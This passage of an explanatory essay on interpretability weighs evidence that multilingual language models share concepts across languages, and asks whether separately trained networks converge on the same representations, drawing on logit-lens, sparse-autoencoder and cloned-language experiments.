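| 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |

Sharing can be as good evidence as the alignment of separate models in the earlier table if it rarely occurs without matching structure, but it provides no support if reuse pressure produces it regardless of structure. This model gives the sceptic's 0.95 and 0.85 only if the probability of sharing is about 0.96 with matching structure and 0.84 without it. The two sides can therefore agree about the form of the argument and disagree mainly about s.

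This indirect support can raise the probability of convergence to at most 0.9, even if we become certain that the structures match, because separate networks might still fail to find the structure or might represent it differently. The support also depends on what we already know. Someone who is already sure that English and French have matching structure learns nothing about convergence from a model that shares concepts between them. Dictionaries and translators have long worked well, which is good evidence of such structure, so sharing between related languages probably adds little indirect support. Sharing between images and text may add more, because the match is less obvious.

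### Evidence from small models

The common cause is known in Doshi and colleagues' artificial languages. A grammar generates the sentences by expanding abstract symbols into more concrete ones over four levels, and each pair of languages shared the rules at the top one, two or three levels. In a single network trained on both languages, translated sentences had more similar geometry in the middle layers when the languages shared more levels. Networks trained separately on the two languages also developed similar geometry.

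Doshi and colleagues explain both results without reuse. They worked out the best possible procedure for predicting the next token and built a theoretical network that follows it. This network keeps information about the two languages in perpendicular directions. The two languages' geometries still resemble each other because predicting either language requires inferring the same abstract symbols.

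This suggests that a multilingual model that keeps its languages in separate directions but arranges them in the same pattern may be better evidence for convergence than one that merges them. Reuse is less likely to explain the match in the first model. However, we can't determine the value of s from the experiment, because every pair of languages shared at least one level of grammar.

A network may not match individual concepts across two languages even when the languages have identical structure. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small networks on two "languages" with separate tokens for the numbers from 0 to 112. In the simplest condition, both languages contained only addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. The networks learned to add almost perfectly in both languages, but the average cosine similarity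 between the two languages' representations of the same answer was only 0.015.

The reason is that addition does not reveal which number is which. Doubling every number turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 4 + 6 = 10, which is also true. Riemenschneider and Frank showed that 12,656 relabellings, including the correct one, preserve every sum. They then added other tasks that rule out some of these alternatives:

| Training tasks | Answers whose identity the tasks fix | Average cosine, answer 0 | Average cosine, other answers |
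|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.051 | 0.015 |
| Addition and a second copy of it | None | −0.083 | 0.003 |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.907 | −0.016 |
| Addition and choosing the larger number | All | 0.875 | 0.843 |

Subtraction identifies zero because any number minus itself is zero, and only zero became aligned. Choosing the larger number depends on the order of all the numbers, so together with addition it leaves only the correct matching. The second copy of addition had almost no effect, which indicates that the type of task mattered more than the amount of training.

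The alignment also affected what the networks could transfer. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier in one language to recognise sums equal to a target number, then tested it in the other. In networks that had learned addition and subtraction, the classifier was right 81 per cent of the time when the target was zero and 52 per cent when it was one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

In every condition, though, the network used much the same set of directions for its answers in both languages. For addition alone, the overlap between the two languages' sets was 0.944 out of 1. Between separately trained networks it was 0.216, about the same as for random directions. Removing one language's directions almost destroyed the network's accuracy in the other language, while removing directions found in a separately trained network had almost no effect.

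Shared directions within one network are poor evidence for convergence between networks, because joint training produced them even when the individual numbers did not match. Low overlap between separate networks is not evidence against convergence either, since networks can converge even if one's directions are a rotation of the other's. The alignment of individual numbers is more promising evidence, because it depended on relations in the data that might also restrict how separate networks can arrange the numbers. But Riemenschneider and Frank did not test that. Both of their languages also always described the same arithmetic, so their experiment cannot show how often sharing would occur between languages with different structures.

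### Galton's problem

Ten multilingual models may provide little more evidence of convergence than one. If each contributed an independent likelihood ratio of 1.12, together they would raise the probability of convergence from 0.50 to 0.75. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if, once we know whether C is true, one model's result doesn't help us predict another's. Reuse pressure violates this condition, because if it produces sharing in one multilingual model, it probably does so in the others.

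Anthropologists faced a similar difficulty in the 1880s. Tylor (1889), in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, tabulated the customs of about 350 peoples and looked for those that occurred together more often than chance would predict. For example, 22 peoples both named parents after their child and had husbands live among their wives' families, while chance would have predicted 11. Tylor hoped to infer causes that acted on all of humanity.

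The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these peoples might have inherited or borrowed their customs from a common source. According to *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018), the objection is that such customs are copies of one original and do not count as independent results of a general cause. This objection became known as Galton's problem.

Ignoring non-independence can lead to serious errors. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection. By chance alone, researchers using a standard analysis would find a relationship in 5 per cent of the simulations. The rate rose to as much as 77 per cent when both variables were strongly clustered by geography, and to 36 per cent when they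 were strongly clustered by cultural ancestry. The researchers also reanalysed 12 published correlations between nations and found that half were compatible with no association once they controlled for proximity and ancestry.

A model trained on ten languages gives us 45 language pairs to compare, but they all share one set of weights. Counting them as 45 tests of convergence would repeat Tylor's mistake of treating related cases as independent. Training more multilingual models from scratch helps rule out accidents of a single training run, but each new model is under the same pressure to reuse concepts across languages. The extra results would make us more confident that joint training leads to sharing, but would do little to change our confidence in convergence.

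Biologists make a related distinction between similarities that come from shared descent and those that evolved independently. Bromham and colleagues note that Darwin saw the danger of misreading traits that species had inherited from a common ancestor. Similarities inside one network are even less independent than similarities between related species. A shark's left and right fins match because one developmental process builds both, so biologists wouldn't count them as a design that evolved twice.

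Separate weights do not fully solve the problem, because languages themselves are not independent. Bromham points out in *Solving Galton's problem* that related languages tend to resemble each other and that languages from the same area share many influences. An English and a French model might therefore agree partly because the two languages share a history. Agreement between models of distant languages would be harder to explain this way.

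### Ruling out rival explanations

In philosophy of science, robustness analysis means checking whether a result persists across different methods. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several simplified models agree despite their different false assumptions, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt made the idea more precise. If three methods each have a 20 per cent chance of misleading us, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead us is only 0.8 per cent, though complete independence may be unrealistic.

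Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that good scientific evidence often fails to meet this standard. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from the pollen of one plant jiggling in water. He saw the same motion with pollen from other plants, and then with powdered minerals. These experiments shared much of their method, so a fault in one could easily have affected the rest. They were still valuable because each new one ruled out an explanation the earlier ones had left open. Other pollens showed that the motion was not peculiar to the first plant, and minerals showed that it did not depend on a vital force in living matter.

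On Schupbach's account, a new observation adds support for a hypothesis when the hypothesis would lead us to expect it and a surviving rival would lead us to expect its absence. By that standard, finding shared concepts in another multilingual model adds almost no support for convergence. We would expect that finding both under convergence and under its main rival, which holds that sharing comes only from reuse and that separate networks would not converge. Alignment between separately trained networks would add support, because the rival predicts that it will not occur.

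Suppose that convergence and this rival each have a probability of 0.4, with 0.2 left for all other explanations, and that sharing in multilingual models fits all of them equally well. Now suppose that separate networks align. This result is certain under convergence, impossible under the rival, and has a probability of 0.5 under the other explanations. The probability of convergence therefore rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. Schupbach shows more generally that the minimum gain depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Reuse explains sharing in multilingual models very well, so ruling it out as the full explanation makes convergence much more probable.

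Reuse and convergence may both be real. On Schupbach's account, two compatible hypotheses still compete if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. Once reuse explains why a multilingual model shares concepts across languages, that sharing gives no further reason to believe in convergence, even if convergence is true.

Zhou and colleagues compared separately trained monolingual models on translated sentences. With one method of averaging over tokens, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78. It fell to 0.17 when they paired each sentence with one that was not its translation. Both comparisons used the same models and sentences, so similar architecture alone cannot explain the higher score.

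In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreement is between theoretical models, such as simplified equations for predators and prey. Those limits probably matter less here, because researchers study trained networks by measuring them, much as Brown studied particles.

### Agreement between similar learners

Agreement between separate networks rules out common weights as the cause, but it does not show that the networks have converged on reality. The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a more modest explanation based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both need to swim fast and efficiently. But that shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which are aquatic predators without spines, have quite different bodies.

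By analogy, separate networks may form the same concepts because they learn from similar data under similar pressures, such as the need to compress information. Their agreement could then be widespread and useful but break down when the architecture or training changes. The essay's author argues that this explains most of the evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis. If so, agreement between similar networks is strong evidence that such networks converge, but it is about equally likely under this explanation and the hypothesis (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it does little to decide between them.

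Image classifiers show how limited agreement can be. They usually label ordinary photographs as people do, but a barely visible change can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. The essay describes an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. Changing these classifiers' answers required alterations that also made sense to people, such as adding spikes to an elephant to turn it into a dinosaur. The closer match with human concepts therefore depended on how the researchers presented images to the network.

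One reader replied that the important question is how universal the shared pressures are. If convergence requires only accurate prediction and efficient use of time and memory, almost any capable learner should converge, and the contrast with the platonic hypothesis is much weaker. If it also requires a particular architecture or human-written text, the agreement may reflect those conditions. Two networks with different architectures and training data would therefore be a better test than two with the same design trained on similar web text.

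## Studies of finished multilingual models

Researchers have found shared representations in many multilingual models. In most studies, they compare a finished model's activations for text in different languages, then alter those activations to see whether the output changes as expected. In a few, they use copies of the model that developers saved during training.

### Similar vectors in the middle layers

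Wu and colleagues tested the semantic hub hypothesis on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They gave the sentences to four language models and recorded the vector for the last token at every layer. Llama-2 and Llama-3 learned mostly from English text; Baichuan-2, mostly from Chinese; and BLOOM, from a fairly balanced mixture of languages. In all four models, a sentence's vector was more similar to its translation's vector than to those of unrelated sentences, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

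They then used a technique called the logit lens to see which words the middle layers were closest to. A model normally makes its prediction by comparing only its final vector with its output vectors. The logit lens makes the same comparison with the vector from an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. At each layer, they compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was more probable than a random token. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English token was more probable than the Chinese one, even though the model was reading Chinese and about to produce it.

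Arithmetic gave similar results. The vectors for "5+3" and "five plus three" are similar, as expected, because "5" and "five" have similar vectors. But "5+3" was also more similar to "two plus six", which has the same value, than to expressions with different values. Wu and colleagues also examined 6,923 commas inside Python lists such as "[1.0, 2.0,". In the middle layers, the English word "and" scored higher than the token that actually came next, and the order reversed only in the final layers. The team found related effects for images and audio in models that accept those inputs.

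Shared words can make two inputs look similar even if the model has not represented their meaning. To control for this, Wu and colleagues paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas stating who sold what to whom. They then swapped the two names in each formula, which left the words the same but made the meaning wrong. The models generally represented each sentence as more similar to the correct formula than to the swapped one, but BLOOM did so barely more often than chance. BLOOM had passed the translation test, so a model can share representations between two languages without sharing them between language and logic.

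### Features that several languages use

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find which properties two activation vectors share, because the similarity of the whole vectors does not show this. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activation vectors by adding together a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a candidate feature, which people can often interpret from the texts that activate it. For example, those texts might all contain plural nouns.

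Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. More than 90 per cent of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's activations and listed the 32 autoencoder features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier.

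For some concepts, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50 per cent (the features in common divided by all the features on either list), or about 21 of the 32 features on each list. One feature appeared on the lists of all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature on at least two languages' lists reduced the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama-3 to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64 per cent.

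The measured overlap may be somewhat inflated because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the autoencoders on mostly English text. An autoencoder with few features specific to Turkish would have to represent Turkish sentences using features it learned from English. But the autoencoders also reconstructed activations for other languages well, which makes a large distortion less likely.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They found that features for the concept of smallness were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer.

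*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the antonym study with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and examined individual neurons instead of a learned set of features. The prompts covered six adjectives in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language of the prompt, and tens encoded either the adjective, such as "hot", or the attribute it describes, such as temperature. The attribute neurons were all in the middle layers, while the language neurons were most common in the final ones. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for the relation "opposite of". Since both studies found the separation between concept and language, it is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's method.

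### Moving a concept between languages

To test whether models use these similarities, Wu and colleagues computed the difference between the middle-layer vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad". They added this difference to Llama-3's activations while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as a difference computed from Spanish or Chinese words, usually with little loss of fluency.

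Wu and colleagues' arithmetic intervention also led Llama to adjust the rest of its calculation to fit the altered number. Given "4=1+", a model would normally continue with "3". The researchers used English number words to construct a vector that should reduce the next number by one, and added it at the plus sign. Llama then produced "2" followed by "+1", which kept the equation correct. With the best setting, this happened in more than 90 per cent of 846 sums.

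Brinkmann and colleagues intervened on single grammatical features while Llama-3-8B translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Strengthening one feature often changed a present-tense translation to the past tense, or a singular to a plural, and it rarely affected the other grammatical concepts they tested. For some concepts, though, changing one feature was often not enough. They also had to set features to values outside the normal range, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense. This limits what we can infer from the experiment about how the model uses those features in ordinary text.

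A method that Dumas and colleagues introduced in 2025 separates the concept from the output language more directly. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, describe and extend it. To transfer the concept "mill", for example, one would:

1. Ask the model to translate the word for "mill" from Spanish to English, from Polish to Russian, and between several other pairs of languages.
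2. Save the activations at the last token of that word in each prompt, and average them.
3. Ask the model to translate a different word, the Estonian for "skirt", into French.
4. Replace the activations at the matching position with the average, from a middle layer onwards.

If the model answers "moulin", the French for "mill", the concept came from the average and the choice of French came from the new prompt. Neither French nor Estonian contributed to the average, so the model must have encoded "mill" from the other languages in a form it can also use to produce French.

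Körner and colleagues applied this to 256 pairs of concepts in EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. For most combinations of input and output language, the model produced the transferred concept at least about as often as it correctly translated that concept without intervention.

Some of the apparent improvement came from resolving ambiguous words. The French "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". In ordinary translation the model sometimes chose "avocado", which counted as an error. But most languages have separate words for the two, so averaging over their words for "lawyer" excluded the fruit, and the model answered "attorney". Körner and colleagues concluded that such gains reflect a different choice of meaning rather than a better ability to translate.

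These interventions show that a model uses its shared representations. They don't test whether separately trained models converge, because they all move activations within one network, whose later layers learned to use its own earlier layers' representations. The constructed models P and Q arrange their concepts differently, yet moving the activation for the French word "chat" into an English prompt about dogs should produce the answer "cat" in both. The interventions therefore make us more confident that sharing exists, but they don't make sharing better evidence for convergence.

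### How early sharing appears

A model might learn each language separately and merge them later, or it might share concepts almost from the start. To investigate this, Körner and colleagues repeated their experiment on 26 copies of EuroLLM, saved at different points during its training on about four trillion tokens.

The transferred activations came either from an average over many language pairs, none of which included English, or from a prompt in which the model only had to copy an English word. English made up the largest share of the training data, so if the model had first developed separate concepts for each language, the English activations should have worked well long before the average did. They led only slightly early in training when the output was English, and for Chinese and Russian output the average usually worked as well or better. Shared concepts therefore seem to have appeared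 early in training.

The model later got better at expressing those concepts in particular languages. In the last tenth of training, the developers used more high-quality text and added translations between many languages. Earlier translations had mostly been to or from English. Translation accuracy then rose, especially for languages with less training data, such as Estonian and Finnish.

The neural race would predict early sharing, because pathways that serve several languages should learn faster than separate ones. Early sharing is harder to explain if a network begins to share only when it runs out of room for separate representations. However, EuroLLM's training data included translations from the start, which may have helped link the languages.

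Körner and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 7B, a model trained on an English corpus that probably contained small amounts of other languages by accident. They found signs of shared concepts in this model too, but the transfer was less successful and improved during training. The multilingual text in EuroLLM's data may therefore have helped sharing to appear early.

### Language-specific features and larger models

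Other studies have looked for what languages do not share. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were each specific to one of 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, while features active across nine or more languages were more common in the early to middle layers.

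Andrylie and colleagues counted only features that were active on more than 10 per cent of a language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its example texts. A feature for a rare French idiom would not qualify, however specific it was to French, so the 540 features should not be taken as a measure of how little of the model is language-specific.

Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Activating them could switch the model's output to that language. These results are compatible with shared concepts, since a model that represents "dog" and "chien" alike still needs some way to choose between the two words.

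Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, present a stronger challenge. They gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The larger models were more accurate, but the consistency of their answers across languages improved little in comparison.

Lim and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of answers in English and in the language of the question. The English versions were more probable in the middle layers of the smaller models, but in the larger models the versions in the question's language tended to be more probable. They also plotted the activations for 50 reading questions in several languages. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the activations for different languages largely overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27-billion-parameter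 model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then formed separate clusters.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the difference affected performance by adding a vector that moved the activations for other languages towards those for English. The smaller models became more accurate, and their answers agreed more with their English answers. The larger models benefited less, perhaps because they could already retrieve what they had learned in each language separately.

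Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about size, finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Wu and colleagues found that versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters still favoured English in their middle layers, much like the versions with 7 or 8 billion.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what was measured. Anthropic counted features active in more than one language, while Lim and colleagues measured whether activations were closer to English words or to words in the question's language. A model could use the same concept features for French and English but also have a strong feature that marks a text as French. The two languages would then share a high proportion of features, but the logit lens would still show mostly French words for French text. A strong language feature could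 also separate the languages in a plot, because the plot shows the directions along which activations vary most.

Comparing finished models reveals little about the effect of size alone, even when they are all measured the same way, because models of different sizes may also differ in their training. Such comparisons therefore don't settle whether a larger network shares less because it has more room, as Hinton's argument from economy implies.

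### The same layout in separate models

Concept sharing is usually strongest in the middle layers, and researchers have now found this pattern in models from several developers. The developers trained these models separately, so the pattern is a regularity across models, which is distinct from the sharing within each one.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested how much the pattern depends on the training data. They trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text. They trained a fifth model on only the other four languages, in equal amounts.

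To study these models they used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder's features take their input from one layer and help to reproduce the results of processing in that layer and later ones, so researchers can follow a feature's effects through the network. Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages:

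score = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

where pₗ is the share of the feature's active text samples that are in language l. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two scores about 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

In all five models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. In the model without English, it peaked at layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues also found this pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta. They concluded that the pattern is a property of the architecture and does not require a dominant language.

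The evidence that no dominant language is needed is good, but the evidence about architecture is weaker. Four smaller models, with only four layers, had similar scores throughout. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size, but they trained those models on simple children's stories instead of web text, so the difference in data may also have contributed.

They also suggest that shared multilingual spaces provide some support for the platonic representation hypothesis. The recurring layout adds little to that support because it has a simpler explanation. A language model has to read and write tokens in particular languages, so its first and last layers must handle language-specific information. If it shares anything across languages, as reuse pressure could lead it to do, the middle layers are the most likely place.

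The score also does not measure what a feature represents. Two models could both have their most multilingual features at layer 6 but use them to represent different concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the amount of overlap between languages was mostly consistent between Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, but this also does not show whether a gender feature in one model corresponds to a gender feature in the other.

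There are already some known differences between the shared spaces. The table gives the language whose words were closest to the middle-layer activations in several models:

| Model | Main training language | Closest language in the middle layers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 and Llama-3 | English | English, even for Chinese text | Wu and colleagues |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Chinese, even for English text | Wu and colleagues |
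| BLOOM | None | No clear language; often symbols without a clear meaning | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | English | English | Lim and colleagues |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | English | The language of the question, from layer 22 | Lim and colleagues |

Llama, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM each represented translations of the same text similarly, but models that share concepts between the same two languages can still differ in what their shared vectors contain. Training data seems to account for much of this difference. Harrasse and colleagues likewise found that the overlap between the language features of English and those of other languages rose from 77 to 84 per cent as the proportion of English in the training data increased.

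However, two models can differ in anchoring and still arrange their concepts in the same way. Suppose one model represents "dog", "cat", "car" and "bus" as (2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 3), (−1, −2, 3) and (−2, −1, 3), whatever the input language. A second model uses the same vectors except that the last number is −3. In both models, the output vector is (2, 1, 1) for the English word "dog" and (2, 1, −1) for its Chinese translation.

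In the first model, the vector for "dog" has an inner product of 8 with the English output vector and 2 with the Chinese one. In the second model, these values are reversed. The logit lens would therefore show English in the first model and Chinese in the second. But the third number is the same for every concept within a model, so subtracting the mean removes it, and the CKA between the two models is exactly 1.

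Llama and Baichuan-2 could differ only in this superficial way, or they could organise their concepts quite differently. The logit lens cannot distinguish these possibilities because it compares each model's activations only with that model's own output vectors. A test would need to give both models the same sentences and compare the resulting patterns of similarity.

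## Experiments that vary how much one network can share

A finished multilingual model might share concepts because of its vocabulary, its size, its mix of languages or something else about its training. To find out which of these matter, researchers have trained models from scratch and changed one thing at a time. Their experiments test the sceptic's premise that training favours using the same weights for several languages.

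### Separating words and layers

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained bilingual versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Each model had eight layers and learned from text in English and in French, Russian or Chinese, with no sentences marked as translations of each other.

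To measure sharing, the researchers trained each model further on a task in English, then tested it on the same task in its other language. The task, XNLI, is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing is right about 33 per cent of the time. A model trained on the task in English can do it in Russian only if its representations of the two languages are similar in the respects that the task uses.

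Words such as "Paris" and "DNA" appear in text in many languages, and earlier researchers had suggested that these shared words help a model connect the languages. Wu, Conneau and colleagues removed this overlap by giving every word a separate token in each language. In other models, they gave each language its own copy of some of the lower layers.

| What the two languages do not share | French | Russian | Chinese | Average accuracy (%) |
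|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing separated | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| Tokens | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| Layers 1 to 3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| Layers 1 to 6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 | 47.6 |
| Input vectors and layers 1 to 6 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 40.6 |

Giving each language its own tokens lowered the score by about 1 point, while giving each its own weights in six of the eight layers lowered it by about 23. Concept sharing between the languages therefore depended much more on shared weights than on shared tokens. Wu, Conneau and colleagues suggest that the languages' representations have similar shapes even without joint training, as the team found in separately trained models, and that a joint model saves capacity by aligning them.

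Even the models with six separate layers passed both languages through the same top two layers. That was not enough to align English with Chinese, so sharing some weights does not guarantee shared representations. The two languages may still have had the same geometry despite the low scores, with the separate layers orienting it differently.

### Which similarities between languages matter

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed shared words in a different way. They shifted the code of every character in English text by a large constant. The resulting "Fake-English" kept the grammar of English but had no characters in common with any other language in the study. It is a cloned language, a copy with identical structure and its own token symbols.

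A BERT model trained on Fake-English and Spanish scored 70.9 per cent on the Spanish version of XNLI, compared with 72.3 per cent for one trained on ordinary English and Spanish. The difference was 0.7 points for Russian and 0.5 for Hindi.

Common structure mattered more. When K and colleagues scrambled the word order of both languages during the initial training, accuracy fell from 70.9 to 62.5 per cent in Spanish and from 59.6 to 43.1 per cent in Hindi. When they replaced the Spanish, Hindi or Russian text with random words from that language, drawn at their usual frequencies, accuracy fell to between 34 and 36 per cent, close to guessing. This second result is hard to interpret because a model whose only Spanish text is random words learns little Spanish that it could share.

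Sharing was incomplete even with normal text. The model trained on Fake-English and Spanish scored 78.5 per cent when both sentences were in Fake-English and 70.9 per cent when both were in Spanish, but only 58 to 61 per cent when the sentences were in different languages. If translations had interchangeable representations, mixing the languages should have lowered the score only slightly. K and colleagues suggest that the model may solve the task by matching words in one sentence to words in the other, which would need closer alignment between the languages than the single-language tests do.

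### Preventing BERT from sharing

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, investigated what stops a network from sharing. They trained very small BERT models on a simplified English New Testament and a clone of it. A model took less than 40 minutes to train, so they could test many variations and repeat each five times.

They used vectors from the input layer and from layer 8 to measure how often the nearest neighbour of a word or sentence was its exact counterpart in the other language. Their multilinguality score is the average success rate, from 0 to 1.

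Two cloned languages have no words in common, but an ordinary BERT model still links them in three ways. It uses the same position embeddings, vectors that encode where a word stands in a sentence, for both languages. It also uses the same special tokens for both, such as the one that marks a hidden word. During training, it sometimes replaces a word with a random one, which can come from the other language.

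| Change to the model or its data | Multilinguality score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate position embeddings | 0.30 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| No random replacement from either language | 0.68 |
| All three of these changes | 0.12 |
| A much larger model | 0.58 |
| A much larger model with separate position embeddings | 0.01 |
| A much larger model with all three changes | 0.00 |
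| Reversed word order in one language | 0.01 |
| A different half of the text for each language | 0.25 |

None of the first three changes eliminated sharing alone, but together they nearly did, and in a larger model they eliminated it completely. The models with low scores had still learned both languages. Except for the one trained on different halves of the text, they predicted hidden words in their training data about as well as the original model, or better. A network can therefore learn two identical languages well while sharing almost nothing between them.

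Reversing every sentence in one language had a similar effect. The reversed language keeps all the relations between words, and anyone who knew about the reversal could easily undo it. But the first word of an English sentence now corresponds to the last word of the reversed version, whose position depends on the sentence's length. Dufter and Schütze think this stops the model from combining word and position information in the same way for both languages. A particular architecture can therefore have trouble using structure that two languages share.

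The team also tested larger models trained on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia. Reversing the German text reduced accuracy on German XNLI from 57 to 41 per cent. Separating the positions and special tokens and removing random replacement reduced it to 37 per cent, and reduced Hindi accuracy from 45 to 38 per cent. The main results therefore don't depend on using a tiny biblical corpus.

The timing of sharing may be less general. In the small models, sharing increased late in training, after predictions had almost stopped improving. EuroLLM seemed to share concepts much earlier, and its training on trillions of tokens is closer to how developers train large models.

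### Two Englishes in one network

Only models that fill in gaps, such as BERT, use random replacements and hidden-word markers. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) studied clones in models similar to GPT-2, which predict the next token. The researchers duplicated the vocabulary and encoded each passage from a collection of English books with one of the two copies, chosen at random. A network that represented the copies as one language could do as well as an English-only model trained on all the books.

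The comparison uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A joint model trained on equal amounts of the two clones had a perplexity of 26.1. An English-only model reached 21.9 with the same total amount of text and 25.3 with half of it, so the joint model would have done better on either clone if it had never seen the other.

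The network had hardly aligned the two clones. The average cosine similarity between the input vectors for a word and its copy was 0.02. This similarity rose to 0.28 when one clone made up 90 per cent of the text. The network's perplexity on the rarer clone was then 32.8, better than the 48.4 of an English-only model trained on the same small amount of text.

Schäfer and colleagues also compared gradients, the directions in which training on a passage would change the weights. The cosine similarity between the gradients for a passage and its copy was 0.07 with equal amounts of text from each clone and 0.53 with the 90/10 split. So in the balanced model, a change that improved predictions in one clone did almost nothing for the other.

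A plausible explanation is that the network learns the dominant clone first, and can then reduce its errors on the rarer one fastest by connecting that clone's tokens to weights that already work. With equal amounts of text, it learns neither clone first. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers used a 90/10 split for the first half of training and reversed it for the second, so the network saw equal amounts of both clones overall. One clone ended with a perplexity of 26.5, slightly worse than with an equal split throughout, but the other improved to 24.4.

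The effect of imbalance was weaker with real languages. When French made up 10 per cent of the text, it benefited from the dominance of English, but the benefit disappeared with longer training. The representations of English and French sentences were also no more similar in the unbalanced models than in the balanced ones. Imbalance may therefore matter mainly when the two languages match token for token.

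### Redundant copies at larger scale

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained larger models for longer, with up to eight clones. Their base vocabulary had 16,384 tokens, so if "dog" were token 500 in the first clone, it would be token 16,884 in the second. The models had between 1.1 million and about 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and were trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text.

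At every model size, models with more clones learned more slowly and made worse predictions at the end of training. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, two clones raised the final perplexity by about 17 per cent and four raised it by about 36 per cent. At about 1 billion parameters, two clones still raised it by about 16 per cent.

When Howe and Wingate replaced the second clone with random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as an English-only one. When they used Russian instead, it learned English less efficiently, as it had with the second clone. The model seems to have lost efficiency because it used some of its capacity to relearn the same structure in other symbols.

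Two tests show that the same architecture could have avoided this drop in performance. Normally, each copy of a word starts training with its own random vector. In the first test, the researchers gave all the copies of a word the same starting vector but let training change them separately. The model performed as well as one trained on a single copy of English.

In the second test, the researchers duplicated a finished English-only model's input vectors and the corresponding output weights for two, four or eight clones. After further training for only 2 per cent as long as the original run, each new model performed as well as the English-only one. So weights that work for all the clones exist, but ordinary training from random vectors does not find them.

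Howe and Wingate then tried to help the models find these solutions. They first added parallel text, so that in some training examples the same passage appeared in one clone and then in another, with a marker for translation. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly. But for most numbers of clones, their ordinary predictions did not improve, so a network can learn to convert one language into another without using the connection between them for anything else.

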